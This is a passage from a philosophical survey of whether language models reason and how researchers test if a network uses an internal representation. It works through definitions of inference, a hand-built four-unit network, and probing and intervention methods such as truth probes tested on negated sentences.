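But reasoning can't consist only of indifference to content. A program that finds the noun after "are" and copies it into the answer would apply the same procedure to blickets, wugs and any other noun. Given that *no* blickets are daxes and that this is a blicket, it would still answer "dax", because its procedure ignores the words "all" and "no". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require sensitivity to logical words, although they leave open whether the mind's built-in logic is a good one.

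We also can't require a reasoner to ignore content completely, because people don't. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. They also do better on a well-known logic puzzle when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found similar effects in language models. Human reasoning seems to mix both kinds of computation, so a sensible definition would require some non-content-specific steps but allow content-specific ones too.

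Cameron Buckner (2019), who co-wrote the survey, proposes a still weaker requirement, which he calls a "lower bound" for inference. He wants to include animals that think flexibly but have no language. On such a view, according to the survey, representations can resemble maps or models instead of sentences, and the rules need not be logical. An animal can compare a new situation with what it already represents, classify it by similarity and act on a rule of thumb that works well in its environment. Suppose an animal has learned that one kind of fruit is good to eat and then finds an unusually large one of a different colour. If it judges from the overall likeness that this fruit is edible too, that could be an inference.

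The lookup table fails even this test, because it only retrieves memorised answers. Whether the associative network passes depends on the details. A single link from "blicket" to "dax" isn't enough, but a network that recognised a new object as a blicket from its overall shape and then formed the right expectations about it might qualify. All neural networks generalise by similarity, so it is hard to say where association stops and inference starts. The survey says that a language model would need general procedures that are sensitive to the structure of its activations. This requirement excludes pure memorisation but leaves open how general the procedures have to be.

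### Exact rule application

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position*, want a definition of reasoning that engineers can use. They object that researchers claim to measure or improve "reasoning" without defining it, which makes it impossible to check whether a test measures it. They worry about "reasoning zombies", systems that sound like reasoners but have no valid reasoning mechanism inside.

On their definition, a system at step *t* has a state with three parts: its current beliefs B(t), the evidence E(t) it has received, and a set of rules R(t). It reasons by repeatedly applying a rule *r* from that set:

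B(t + 1) = r(B(t), E(t + 1))

In our example, B(t) contains "all blickets are daxes", the new evidence is "this is a blicket", and the theorem prover's rule adds "this is a dax" to the beliefs. The rules can deal with probabilities, and the system can learn or revise its rules. But it has to execute each rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes".

This standard is extremely permissive because it does not restrict what the rules can be, although it sounds stricter than anything in Buckner or Shea. Lawrence and Maasch concede in an appendix that a program that answers "4" to every question "vacuously" meets the standard. So does a program that predicts each word from the one before it by counting pairs of words in a body of text. A system may even choose its rules at random.

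The lookup table therefore passes, since "given this text, output that text" is a rule and the table follows it exactly. The associative network also passes if its rule is the arithmetic by which activation spreads, and so does any language model if its rule is the arithmetic its weights define. But a person who handled arguments about blickets correctly nine times out of ten would fail if we took "not sometimes" literally. Lawrence and Maasch say they are not making claims about natural intelligence, but it's still strange to define reasoning in a way that includes the lookup table and excludes this person.

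They answer that meeting the bare definition means little, and that researchers must specify the relevant rules for each subject and show that the system applies those rules. This is much better, because "Does this model apply modus ponens exactly?" is a clear question, and the lookup table and associative network no longer qualify. But which systems count as reasoning now depends on which rules researchers pick, and the definition includes no way to choose them.

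The following table shows how each definition treats the four systems.

| Definition | Lookup table | Associative network | Theorem prover | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking Condition | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bare inferential transition | No | No | Yes, if its formulas count as thoughts | Yes |
| Non-content-specific computation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buckner's lower bound | No | Possibly, if it generalises well | Probably | Yes |
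| Exact application of any rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without slips |
| Exact application of a specified logical rule | No | No | Yes | Only without slips |

### The argument from Markov chains

Højer reaches a negative conclusion about language models through a more mathematical argument. A Markov chain is a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A language model can read at most a fixed number of tokens, L. If we treat the text it is reading as its state, the model is a Markov chain, because that text determines the probability of every possible next token. The model's vocabulary and L are both finite, so the chain has finitely many states.

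The function that assigns these probabilities is called a Markov kernel, and κ(y | x) is the probability it gives to continuation y after text x. Højer calls the kernel of a language model "implicit", because the model computes the probabilities from its weights instead of storing them in a table. He would prefer to say that the model performs *inference*, in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample or making a prediction, and does not reason. Boghossian uses "inference" for something that only a thinker with beliefs can do, so "models infer but do not reason" would make no sense in his vocabulary.

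Højer proposes two measures of how closely a kernel imitates logic:

- **Transformation invariance.** Suppose t rewrites a text x without changing its logic, for example by swapping the order of the premises. The probabilities κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should then differ by no more than a small amount ε. The difference is the "total variation distance", the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of next tokens.
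- **Inferential invariance.** If y follows from x by a logical rule, then κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

A perfectly logical kernel would have ε = 0 and δ = 0. If a model gives "dax" a probability of 0.95 when the premises come in the usual order and 0.80 when they are swapped, then ε is at least 0.15 and δ is at least 0.20.

Both measures need correcting. If we replace "dax" with "fep" throughout the prompt, the logic stays the same but the right answer changes, so a perfect reasoner would get the worst possible score for transformation invariance unless we translated its answers back. If all blickets are both daxes and feps, two conclusions are equally valid. They can't both have a probability above one half, so δ would be at least 0.5 however good the reasoner was.

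A bigger problem with using these measures to support a process definition is that they compare inputs with outputs, so they measure behaviour. A lookup table with the right entries would get perfect scores on every prompt it contained. Højer accepts that the measures would only show how stable the kernel is.

The Markov description does not by itself show that language models do not reason, because a theorem prover running on a laptop is also a finite Markov chain. Its state can be defined as the entire contents of the laptop's memory, and a memory of *n* bits has only 2ⁿ possible states. The current state determines the next one, which therefore has a probability of 1, while all other states have a probability of 0. When the memory contains our two premises, the next relevant state contains them and "this is a dax".

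But the definitions Højer starts from require reasoning to be logical and systematic, and a theorem prover is about as logical and systematic as a system can be. If being a Markov chain ruled out reasoning, it would rule out the theorem prover. The description fits almost any system. An idealised computer with unlimited memory is not a finite Markov chain, but no such computer exists. A person probably is one, if we include the whole physical state of the brain and its surroundings and that state fixes the probabilities of what happens next. Lawrence and Maasch explicitly allow reasoning in which each step depends only on the state before it.

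Højer could reply that the theorem prover's design guarantees its logical consistency, whereas a language model is only as consistent as its training made it. That difference is real, but it does not depend on the Markov description. And if reasoning required guaranteed consistency, people who accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions would not be reasoners either.

### The redescription fallacy

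A true description of a system at one level doesn't rule out a different description at another, but the Markov argument depends on the assumption that it does. Millière and Buckner identify the same mistake, the redescription fallacy, in the inference that a model can only predict tokens because that is its training objective.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* comes close to this mistake. It argues that a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because this is the most common way to complete the sentence in its training data. That may well be right about the Moon. But if we replace "blicket" and "dax" with a new pair of invented nouns, nobody has ever written the sentence before, so the model cannot rely on how often people completed it a certain way. It might copy the noun after "are", follow an association between the sounds of the words,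 or apply a logical rule. "It predicts the next token" is true in all three cases, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

The same paper describes the internal processes of language models as "entirely stochastic", meaning governed by chance, but it also explains why this matters less than it might seem. Whether a process is random depends on what we include in the description. If a man tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit only when it lands heads, his clothes look random to his colleagues but are predictable to anyone who sees the coin. In a language model, the weights and the input fix the probabilities, and chance usually enters only when the model picks a token. A theorem prover that chose at random between equally good proofs would still be proving theorems.

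Pointing out the redescription fallacy removes one bad argument that a model doesn't reason, but it doesn't show that the model does. Some arguments based on a model's design are good. Millière and Buckner accept that mathematicians can prove that certain architectures can't solve certain problems without modifications or extra steps. Such a proof covers every set of weights that training could produce. The training objective supports no such conclusion, because training on the same objective can produce very different mechanisms.

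### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, propose a category between parroting and full human reasoning. They call it "simulated reasoning" and count it as a subset of the reasoning that people do. Models that write a chain of thought imitate a person thinking out loud. They try a path, sometimes correct themselves and build on what they have written. Their reasoning is limited because they lack common sense and experience of the world, and because one wrong step can make all the steps after it wrong.

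Kempt and Lavie argue that people often do something similar. Children learn to reason partly by imitating others, and adults use rules and shortcuts whose basis they have never understood. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, so it seems unfair to set that standard for machines. Kempt and Lavie also consider whether the written steps might describe genuine symbol manipulation inside the model, and see little reason at present to think so.

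The comparison with people is persuasive, since most of us learned long division well before we could say why it works. It is less clear whether Kempt and Lavie are defining reasoning by behaviour or by process. They say that reasoning can be "purely behavioral", but they also describe it as solving problems or producing new information through "one's own intellectual capacity". Block's cheat, who copies the moves of one grandmaster to play against another, does not fit that description because of how he gets his moves. Their account of the models is also partly about process, because they say that a model *uses* its earlier steps to reach later ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

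"Simulated reasoning" looks like an undemanding process definition that requires useful intermediate steps but not understanding. The word "simulated" obscures this, because a simulated calculation still produces the sum, while a simulated storm produces no rain. Kempt and Lavie think reasoning is like calculation in this respect, and their critics think it is more like the storm. "Reasoning without understanding" would describe their proposal better, and would make clear that the disagreement is about whether reasoning requires understanding.

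### How much detail should the definition include?

Every process definition must specify how closely a system's process has to resemble a standard example of reasoning. If the required resemblance is too fine-grained, the definition excludes everything unlike a human brain. For example, a rule that reasoning requires firing neurons would exclude language models regardless of what they do internally, and it would also exclude Block's intelligent Martians. The Taking Condition does not mention brains, but it has a milder form of the same problem, because it excludes the unconscious inferences that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe in people.

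If the required resemblance is too coarse, the definition no longer distinguishes reasoning from other processes. In the extreme case, where the only requirement is to follow some rule exactly, the program that always answers "4" counts as reasoning, though any behavioural definition would reject it.

The problem is harder to notice with a more reasonable condition, such as "uses one procedure for many different contents". Suppose the invented nouns in our argument can be any string of five letters. That allows 26⁵, or about 12 million, nouns and about 140 trillion ordered pairs. As with the 20-digit sums, a model with ten trillion weights could not store all the answers. If it answers correctly for pairs chosen at random, it must use a procedure that works for many contents. Anyone who knew its behaviour and size could conclude, without looking inside, that it met the condition. Among systems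 that could actually exist, nearly the same ones would count as reasoning under this process definition as under a behavioural one.

A process definition differs from a behavioural one only if it specifies more about the procedure. Two models might both answer correctly for every noun anyone has tried, one by applying a single rule to all nouns and the other by applying separately learned rules for words that seem to name animals, tools, foods and so on. A definition that requires a single rule counts only the first as reasoning. One argument for this requirement is that the second model may fail on a noun that fits none of its groups. But people may also rely on such patchworks, since they do much better on the Wason selection task when it involves underage drinkers than when it involves letters and numbers. A definition strict enough to exclude every patchwork could exclude much of what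 people ordinarily call reasoning.

Even the moderate definitions require us to know what the model's internal states are about, because otherwise we cannot decide whether a step from one state to the next is content-specific. If the model's activations cause its answer but do not stand for blickets, daxes or anything else, they have no content for the step to depend on or ignore.

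## What it can mean for a system to use a representation

An activation can cause a model's answer without representing anything, so it needs some further connection to blickets, daxes or plural subjects to represent them. Most proposals say the system must *use* the information in the activation. But "use" has several senses, and people who disagree about whether a model uses a representation may mean different things by the word.

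In the weakest sense, a system uses a state if the state makes a causal difference to what the system does. Stronger senses add further requirements:

- The difference fits what the state is about.
- Design or training gave a later component the job of reading the state.
- The state exists because it carries this information.
- The system can use the state "offline", in planning or imagination, when the thing it stands for is absent.
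- A subject, such as a person, uses the state, and not merely some part of the subject.

The order is only rough, because a state that training once selected might no longer make any difference, much as some cave fish have inherited eyes that cannot see.

### A network with four units

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how some of these senses come apart. Suppose it continues sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". Let n be +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The network has four internal units:

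- z1 = n
- z2 = n
- z3 = 1, whatever the subject is
- z4 = n

The network's preference for "are" over "is" is

2 × z2 × z3

This comes to +2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one. If those are the only two verbs, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, 1/(1 + e^(−preference)), gives "are" a probability of about 0.88 after a plural subject and 0.12 after a singular one. Nothing depends on z1. z4 affects only the chance that the network ends the sentence with a full stop.

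Now take a sentence with a plural subject and reverse the sign of one unit at a time.

| Unit reversed | Information about the subject's number | Preference for "are" | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | Complete | Stays at +2 | Information without effect |
| z2 | Complete | Falls from +2 to −2 | Use for choosing the verb |
| z3 | None | Falls from +2 to −2 | Effect without information |
| z4 | Complete | Stays at +2, but the chance of a full stop changes | Use for another task |

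A probe could read the subject's number perfectly from z1, z2 or z4, but of these only z2 affects the verb. An experimenter who ignored probes and only edited units would wrongly conclude that z3 also carries the subject's number, because reversing it has exactly the same effect as reversing z2. But z3 has the same value in every sentence, so the rest of the network can't get any information about the subject from it.

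### When the effect fits the content

The requirement that a state make a causal difference rules out z1. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace this requirement to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that genuine representations must have causal powers. They want to exclude cases where a probe finds something the model never takes into account. For example, a probe on a network that predicts moves in a board game might recover the list of past moves from the activations and then compute the positions of the pieces, even if the network had never computed them.

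In practice, Goldstein and Levinstein's test requires more than a causal difference. After "I ate these", a language model should rate "apples" as more likely than "apple". If changing the model's representation of "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" more likely, they count this as evidence that the model uses the representation. If the same edit made the model write "quickly" instead, it would make just as much of a causal difference, but nobody would conclude that the model had been using information about number.

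Harding builds this into her account by requiring that the output get worse "in an expected way". In an example she borrows from an anonymous reviewer, a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the edit instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output may be worse, but the tense has changed and the verb is still singular. Harding would take this as a sign that the edit had disturbed some other information in the same activation.

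Even if changing a unit has the expected effect, that is not enough to show that the model uses it to represent number. Setting z3 to 0 removes the preference between "are" and "is", giving each a probability of 50%. The reviewer's example treats exactly this result as evidence, but z3 carries no information about number. We need to establish separately that a unit carries that information.

### Harding's three criteria

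Harding combines these requirements and adds one about error. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a particular task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

To define information, Harding uses a standard measure called mutual information:

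I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property Z before we know the activation h, and H(Z | h) is our uncertainty once we know it. If half of all subjects are plural, we start with one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. Knowing z1, z2 or z4 removes all of it, so each carries one bit of information about number, while z3 removes none and carries zero bits.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers reduce that information in the activation, leave everything else as nearly unchanged as possible, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. To test for misrepresentation, they correct the information and see whether the output improves. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the suspicion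 is right, editing the relevant activation to mark the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Our network could make a similar mistake. Suppose a fault in an earlier layer lets the word "cabinet" set z2 to −1, although the subject is "keys". The network would choose "is", and resetting z2 to +1 would change its choice back to "are". z3 can't misrepresent the subject's number because it carries no information about number.

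Harding calls the criteria building blocks that different theories of representation can specify differently, and she does not present them as a complete theory. The evidence for each criterion can be stronger or weaker, so how much is enough depends partly on what we want to explain.

### Does a representation need a task?

Yetman offers a similar account, in which an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the surrounding conditions don't disrupt it. Yetman claims that the four conditions are together enough for representation, but not that all of them are necessary.

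Harding and Yetman disagree mainly about whether representation is relative to a task. For Harding it is, so z4 does not represent number for the task of choosing a verb, although it may for the task of punctuating. Yetman objects that this makes representations much less useful in explanations. If I have a map of Toronto, this helps explain how I get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how I get between any other two places in the city. On a task-relative account, we seem to need a separate claim for every journey.

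This objection is fair when many tasks draw on the same state, but it is hard to leave tasks out altogether. Yetman requires robust behaviour *related to the feature*, and someone has to decide whether adding a full stop is behaviour related to the subject's number. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Yetman acknowledges that judgements of robustness depend on the task and the environment, and also points out that a realistic sculpture represents someone when it stands in a gallery but not when a person uses it as a weapon. The two accounts are closer than they look, because Harding can test the same state on many tasks, and the more of them the state contributes to, the more it resembles Yetman's map.

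### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Yetman also rejects Harding's third criterion. Harding includes it because correct representations should help explain why a system succeeds, and incorrect ones why it fails. Yetman replies that success and failure also depend on how the system uses the representation. If I hold an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round, I will reliably get lost. And if a map shows only the highways correctly, it will serve me well as long as I stay on them.

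Our network can make the same kind of mistake as the person with the map the wrong way round. Suppose z3 is stuck at −1. z2 still tracks the subject's number perfectly, but the network now always gives the wrong verb the higher probability. Setting z2 to 0 would raise the probability of the right verb from 0.12 to 0.5. Harding's test for use requires the output to get worse, so it would not detect that the network relies on z2. Yetman's account would still count this as use, because reliably choosing the wrong verb is robust behaviour related to number.

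Harding recommends testing for use on inputs that the system gets right, but this network doesn't get any right. She could instead define the task as whatever the network reliably does, so that choosing the wrong verb counts as correct. That would make the test usable, but the definition would no longer specify what the network is supposed to do.

The example shows that correct representation and successful behaviour don't always occur together. It doesn't show that something incapable of being wrong could be a representation. Yetman's map of the highways is inaccurate about the rest of Toronto, and we can say so only because we know what the map is supposed to show. Yetman also argues that knowledge is a representational state and cannot be false. But a person who knows that it is raining is in a state that could have been false if the weather had been different, so knowledge doesn't seem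 to be a counterexample to a criterion that requires only that error be possible in principle.

### Is a relay a representation?

William Ramsey complained that machine learning treats almost any causal step between input and output as a representation. A doorbell shows why this is a problem. When someone presses the button, a current flows through the wire and the bell rings. The current carries information about whether someone is at the door, and cutting the wire stops the bell from ringing. Yet saying that the current represents a visitor seems to add nothing to the explanation that pressing the button closes a circuit, which rings the bell. The wire is only a relay, and z2 is hardly different, since it copies n and passes it on.

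Yetman accepts Ramsey's complaint that the word "representation" is used loosely, and tightens the definition in response. The requirement of robust behaviour is meant to pick out cases in which talk of representations explains something. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel keeps reaching a bird feeder even when conditions change. If we describe only the squirrel's muscle movements and neural firing, we need a different explanation each time, but a single explanation covers every case if we say that it represents where the feeder is and has the goal of getting there.

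Another reply is that knowing what a model has misrepresented helps us predict its other mistakes, as Harding's example of the doctor showed. But this does not clearly exclude the doorbell, because a short circuit can make the bell ring when nobody is there, and people naturally call that a false alarm.

Ramsey's objection seems right about the doorbell and z2. Both pass Harding's first two tests, and the false alarm suggests that they could pass her third, but we can explain everything they do without mentioning representations. Calling a state a representation becomes more useful when many different inputs lead to it and many different outputs depend on it, because one claim about the state then replaces a long list of separate connections. This supports calling the direction for grammatical number that Schiffman found a representation, since reversing it affected many more words than the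 four verbs used to find it. There may therefore be no sharp line between a relay and a representation.

### Having a reader

What a value stands for depends on both what produces it and how the next step responds to it. In the first network, a value of +1 in z2 stands for a plural subject. We could build a second network in which z2 equals −n and the preference for "are" is −2 × z2 × z3. It would choose the same verbs, but +1 in z2 would stand for a singular subject.

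Some theories of representation therefore emphasise the component that responds to a state, which philosophers call the state's *consumer*. Harding cites Ruth Millikan's work as an example and contrasts it with Karen Neander's, which emphasises whatever *produces* the state. In our network, the step that multiplies z2 by z3 is a consumer of z2, while z1 has no consumer.

Shea's account, as Harding describes it, requires the information in a component's state to be *exploitable*, meaning that the correlation between the state and what it represents must hold across a range of cases and for a single reason, not by coincidence. The information must also help to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised.

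Suppose a manufacturing fault in a computer chip makes a little of z1 leak into the calculation of the verb. Reversing z1 would now shift the preference slightly in the right direction, so z1 would carry information about number and have an effect that fits this information. But no component was designed or trained to read z1, and the leak helps only by luck. Someone who requires a consumer that was made to read the state could say that the network does not use z1, even though z1 affects the verb.

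This condition is harder to apply to a language model. Training starts from random weights, so some connections in the trained model may be left over from the random start, while others exist because they improved its predictions. Both kinds have effects, and we can't tell which kind a connection is by looking at its weight. Harding describes a related difficulty. We know exactly what arithmetic the later layers perform on an activation, but not which properties they extract from it, so experimenters have to use probes as stand-ins for those layers.

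### Selected for carrying the information

Requiring that selection or learning produced a state for a reason may also help with the problem of explaining how a representation can be wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the forum post mentioned earlier, describes how this problem arose for the philosopher Fred Dretske, who began by defining representation in terms of information. Suppose you look out of the window at night and mistake a cow for a horse. If your "horse" state occurs whenever there is either a horse outside or a cow at night, it carries the information "horse, or cow at night". But then the state isn't wrong, because there is a cow outside at night. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement.

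The same thing could happen in our network. Suppose z2 is +1 for every plural subject, but also for a singular subject followed by several plural nouns, as in "The key to the cabinets in the offices". We would like to say that z2 wrongly represents the key as plural, but we could equally say that it correctly represents the subject as "plural, or singular and followed by several plural nouns".

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Dretske's solution is that what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of a learning period. If z2 matched the subject's number perfectly during training, then it represents number, and it misrepresents number when it later marks the subject of "The key to the cabinets in the offices" as plural. This works only if the error never occurred in that period. If the training text included similar sentences and z2 already marked their subjects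 as plural, the solution leaves us with the disjunction.

Millikan appeals to what a state is *for*. As the forum post explains, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived. So the function of a heart is to pump blood, even if the heart has stopped. Likewise, a brain state whose function is to indicate horses can malfunction by responding to a cow. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the role of natural selection in language models, so the function of an arrangement of weights is whatever it does to reduce the model's prediction errors.

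That seems a reasonable extension, but knowing that something was selected does not always tell us what it was selected for. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. Neander thinks the states represent small, dark, moving things, in which case a toad that snaps at a pellet on a string has not misrepresented anything. If the states represent flies instead, the toad is mistaken. Neither the toad's behaviour nor its evolutionary history obviously settles which description is right.

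For a language model, the corresponding choice is between the subject's number and the form of the next verb. Training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. If people often wrote "The key to the cabinets in the offices are", then a state that led the model to predict "are" did what training selected it to do. The state would be in error if it represented the subject's number, but not if it represented the form of the next verb. Harding adds that developers train models in several stages with different objectives, so there may be more than one answer to what a state was selected for. It is also unclear whether learning from the examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the weights, counts as the right kind of process.

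A commenter on the forum post rejects the appeal to selection. In their view, mistaking a cow for a horse is an error because it leads to bad predictions, for example about what you will see if you shine a torch on the animal. The commenter wants to be able to say that someone is right or wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, even if this never affected anyone's survival. This view is attractive because we can check a model's predictions without knowing its history. But a bad prediction doesn't show which part of the system was at fault. When z3 is stuck at −1, the network makes bad predictions even though z2 is always correct.

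Requiring representations to have a history of selection has another odd consequence. If someone set a model's weights at random and, by chance, produced an exact copy of a trained model, the two would give the same outputs for every input and respond in the same way to every edit. But only the trained model would have representations. Although this distinction doesn't help predict what the models will do, some philosophers accept this kind of result because they see no other way to explain how a state can be wrong.

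### Using a state when its object is absent

A more demanding view of representation requires offline use, meaning that a system can use a state when the thing it represents is absent, as you do when you plan a journey through Toronto from home in another city. On this view, a state that occurs only in response to the thing it is about is just part of a reaction, however complicated. This requirement would exclude the toad's response to flies and everything in our network, since z2 depends entirely on the subject of the sentence the network is processing.

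Yetman comes close to this idea when introducing representations as stand-ins that we need for thinking about things that aren't immediately present. But neither the four conditions nor Harding's criteria mention absence. There is good reason to leave it out, because a state can guide behaviour flexibly, and be right or wrong, while its object is present. For example, a driver who follows a map through the streets it shows is surely using it as a map.

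The requirement is also ambiguous for language models. If "absent" means absent from the surroundings, nearly every state that stands for something in the world is offline, since a model that reads about Paris isn't in Paris and can't see it. The requirement is much stricter if "absent" means absent from the *text*, but researchers could look for a state that meets it. The state would have to stand for something the text hasn't yet mentioned, such as whether an upcoming subject is singular or plural, and affect the words the model writes before that subject.

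### Use by a subject

When people talk about using a map, they usually mean that a person consults it. If every representation had to be used this way, nothing in a language model would count as one unless the model as a whole were a subject that could consult it.

This can't be right for representations in general. If a subject had to read each internal state before the state could represent anything, the subject would presumably need further internal states to read it, and would have to read those too. This resembles the regress Lewis Carroll described for inference. People also don't consult most of the states that cognitive scientists attribute to them. Yetman's standard examples are unconscious, such as the brain states that track the structure of a sentence. You understand "The keys to the cabinet are missing" without inspecting anything that marks "keys" as the subject.

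The requirement makes more sense for beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a state in a language model should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief. It should be accurate on questions we would expect the model to get right. It should be coherent, so that a model that marks a sentence as true marks its negation as false. It should work uniformly across different subjects. The model should also use it "in a role appropriate for belief" when determining its output.

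Testing this kind of use is harder than testing the use of grammatical number. If we change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, we know that it should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone who wants to save money and can buy a similar record player for $50 in one shop or $75 in another. Suppose a model normally recommends the cheaper one and has an internal state that marks "75 is bigger than 50" as true. If pushing this state towards "false" makes the model recommend the $75 record player because it is "cheaper", that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief.

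But this assumes that the model is trying to help. A model trying to mislead the customer would also rely on its belief about which number is bigger, and it would recommend the $75 record player before the edit. Changing its belief might lead it to give good advice by mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that we can't predict the effects of a belief without a broader understanding of what the model is doing. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

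Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have internal representations, but that a model also needs stable dispositions to act before it can be said to have a mind with beliefs and desires. In 2024 they judged the evidence for these dispositions to be suggestive but not decisive.

### "It drives the output, but the model doesn't use it"

Suppose that researchers edit a state and the model switches from "are" to "is". A critic replies that the state only *drives* the output and that the model does not *use* it as a representation of the subject's number. The critic could mean several things:

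- The state carries no information about the subject's number, like z3. To find out, we can check whether the state varies with the subject.
- The state carries this information, but changing it has an effect that does not fit. Perhaps the edit often turns "is" into "was" as well. We can check this by looking at a wider range of outputs.
- The state affects the output because of something else it stands for, such as the form of the next verb. Here we need sentences in which the two come apart. After "The robots", the verb "repaired" is the same as it would be for one robot, but the sentence might continue with "themselves" instead of "itself". If an edit made at "robots" changes that later word, the state is not only about the form of the next verb.
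- The state matters only when researchers push it outside its normal range. Suppose that z1 affected the verb whenever it was above 5. Setting it to 10 would then change the output, although z1 is never more than 1 in normal operation. Limiting edits to values that the network produces by itself would expose this.
- The state affects the output, but not because training selected it for the information it carries. No edit to the finished model can settle this, because two identical models could have different histories. Researchers would have to study how the state developed during training.
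- The model can't use the state offline. We can test this once the critic has said what has to be absent.
- No subject uses the state. This is testable if the critic says what a subject would do that the model does not, such as pursue the same goals in different situations. If the critic means that nothing in the model is *conscious* of the subject's number, this would be a real difference, but there is no agreed way to test for it.

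A critic might accept the evidence on all these points and still say that the state only drives the output and the model doesn't use it. If the critic can't say what would be different if the model did use it, the dispute is about the word "use", and no experiment could settle it.

Our four-unit network is an extreme case, because we know everything about how it chooses its verbs. One person might say that it uses z2 as a representation of number, because z2 meets Harding's criteria for that task, while another might say that z2 is only a relay, like the wire in a doorbell. Both would predict the same result for every possible edit. In a real language model, people having this same disagreement may well predict different results, because nobody has a formula for which properties each state carries and what depends on them.

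## How use is tested in a network and how the tests mislead

Researchers have five main tests for whether a model uses the subject's grammatical number to choose the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". The tests are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a classifier on the model's activations and leave the model alone | How often the classifier identifies the subject's number |
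| Probing with a control task | Train the same kind of classifier on arbitrary labels too | How much better it does on number than on the arbitrary labels |
| Erasure | Remove the information about number from the activations | Whether the model chooses the wrong verb more often |
| Swapping | Replace all or part of an activation with its value from a sentence about "The key" | Whether the verb becomes singular |
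| Causal abstraction | Make matching changes to the model and to an algorithm it might be following | How often the model's output agrees with the algorithm's |

### Reading information with a probe

To train a probe, researchers run many sentences through the model, record the activation at one word and one layer, and label each activation "singular" or "plural". The simplest common kind, a linear probe, computes

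P(singular | r) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here r is the activation, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained probes like this on BERT, whose activations each contain 768 numbers. At every layer, the probes removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural.

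This is less impressive than it sounds, because activations tend to keep almost everything about the sentence they came from. Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, activations contain as much information as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could therefore derive the grammar on its own, much as the probe in the board-game example derived the positions of the pieces.

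Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggest a way to check for this. They assign each word a label at random, so that "key" might always be heads and "cabinet" always tails. The model was not trained to represent these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Suppose a complicated probe scores 97% on grammatical number and 95% on the random labels, while a linear probe scores 94% and 60%. The complicated probe is more accurate on number, but it could apparently learn almost any labels. The linear probe's 34-point gap, which Hewitt and Liang call its selectivity, makes its result better evidence about the model.

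But a selective probe can still find information that the model does not use. Ravichander and colleagues (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2021) trained networks on data in which a grammatical property made no difference to the right answer, and found that probes could often extract the property anyway.

A probe can also give the wrong idea of how a model stores something. Interventions by Lasri and colleagues showed that BERT relies on separate parts of the activation for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs. Yet a single probe they trained on nouns and verbs together extracted number almost perfectly, which might suggest that BERT has one code for both.

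### Why truth probes failed on "not"

The problem is worse for truth, because so many other properties correlate with it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses probes to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30b, using statements about subjects such as animals and companies (for example, "The hyena has a freshwater habitat"). They trained each probe on all the subjects but one and tested it on the one left out. The probes were right between 69% and 97% of the time, which suggested that they had found something general.

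Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the probes' accuracy on statements about science.

| Layer | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
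| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

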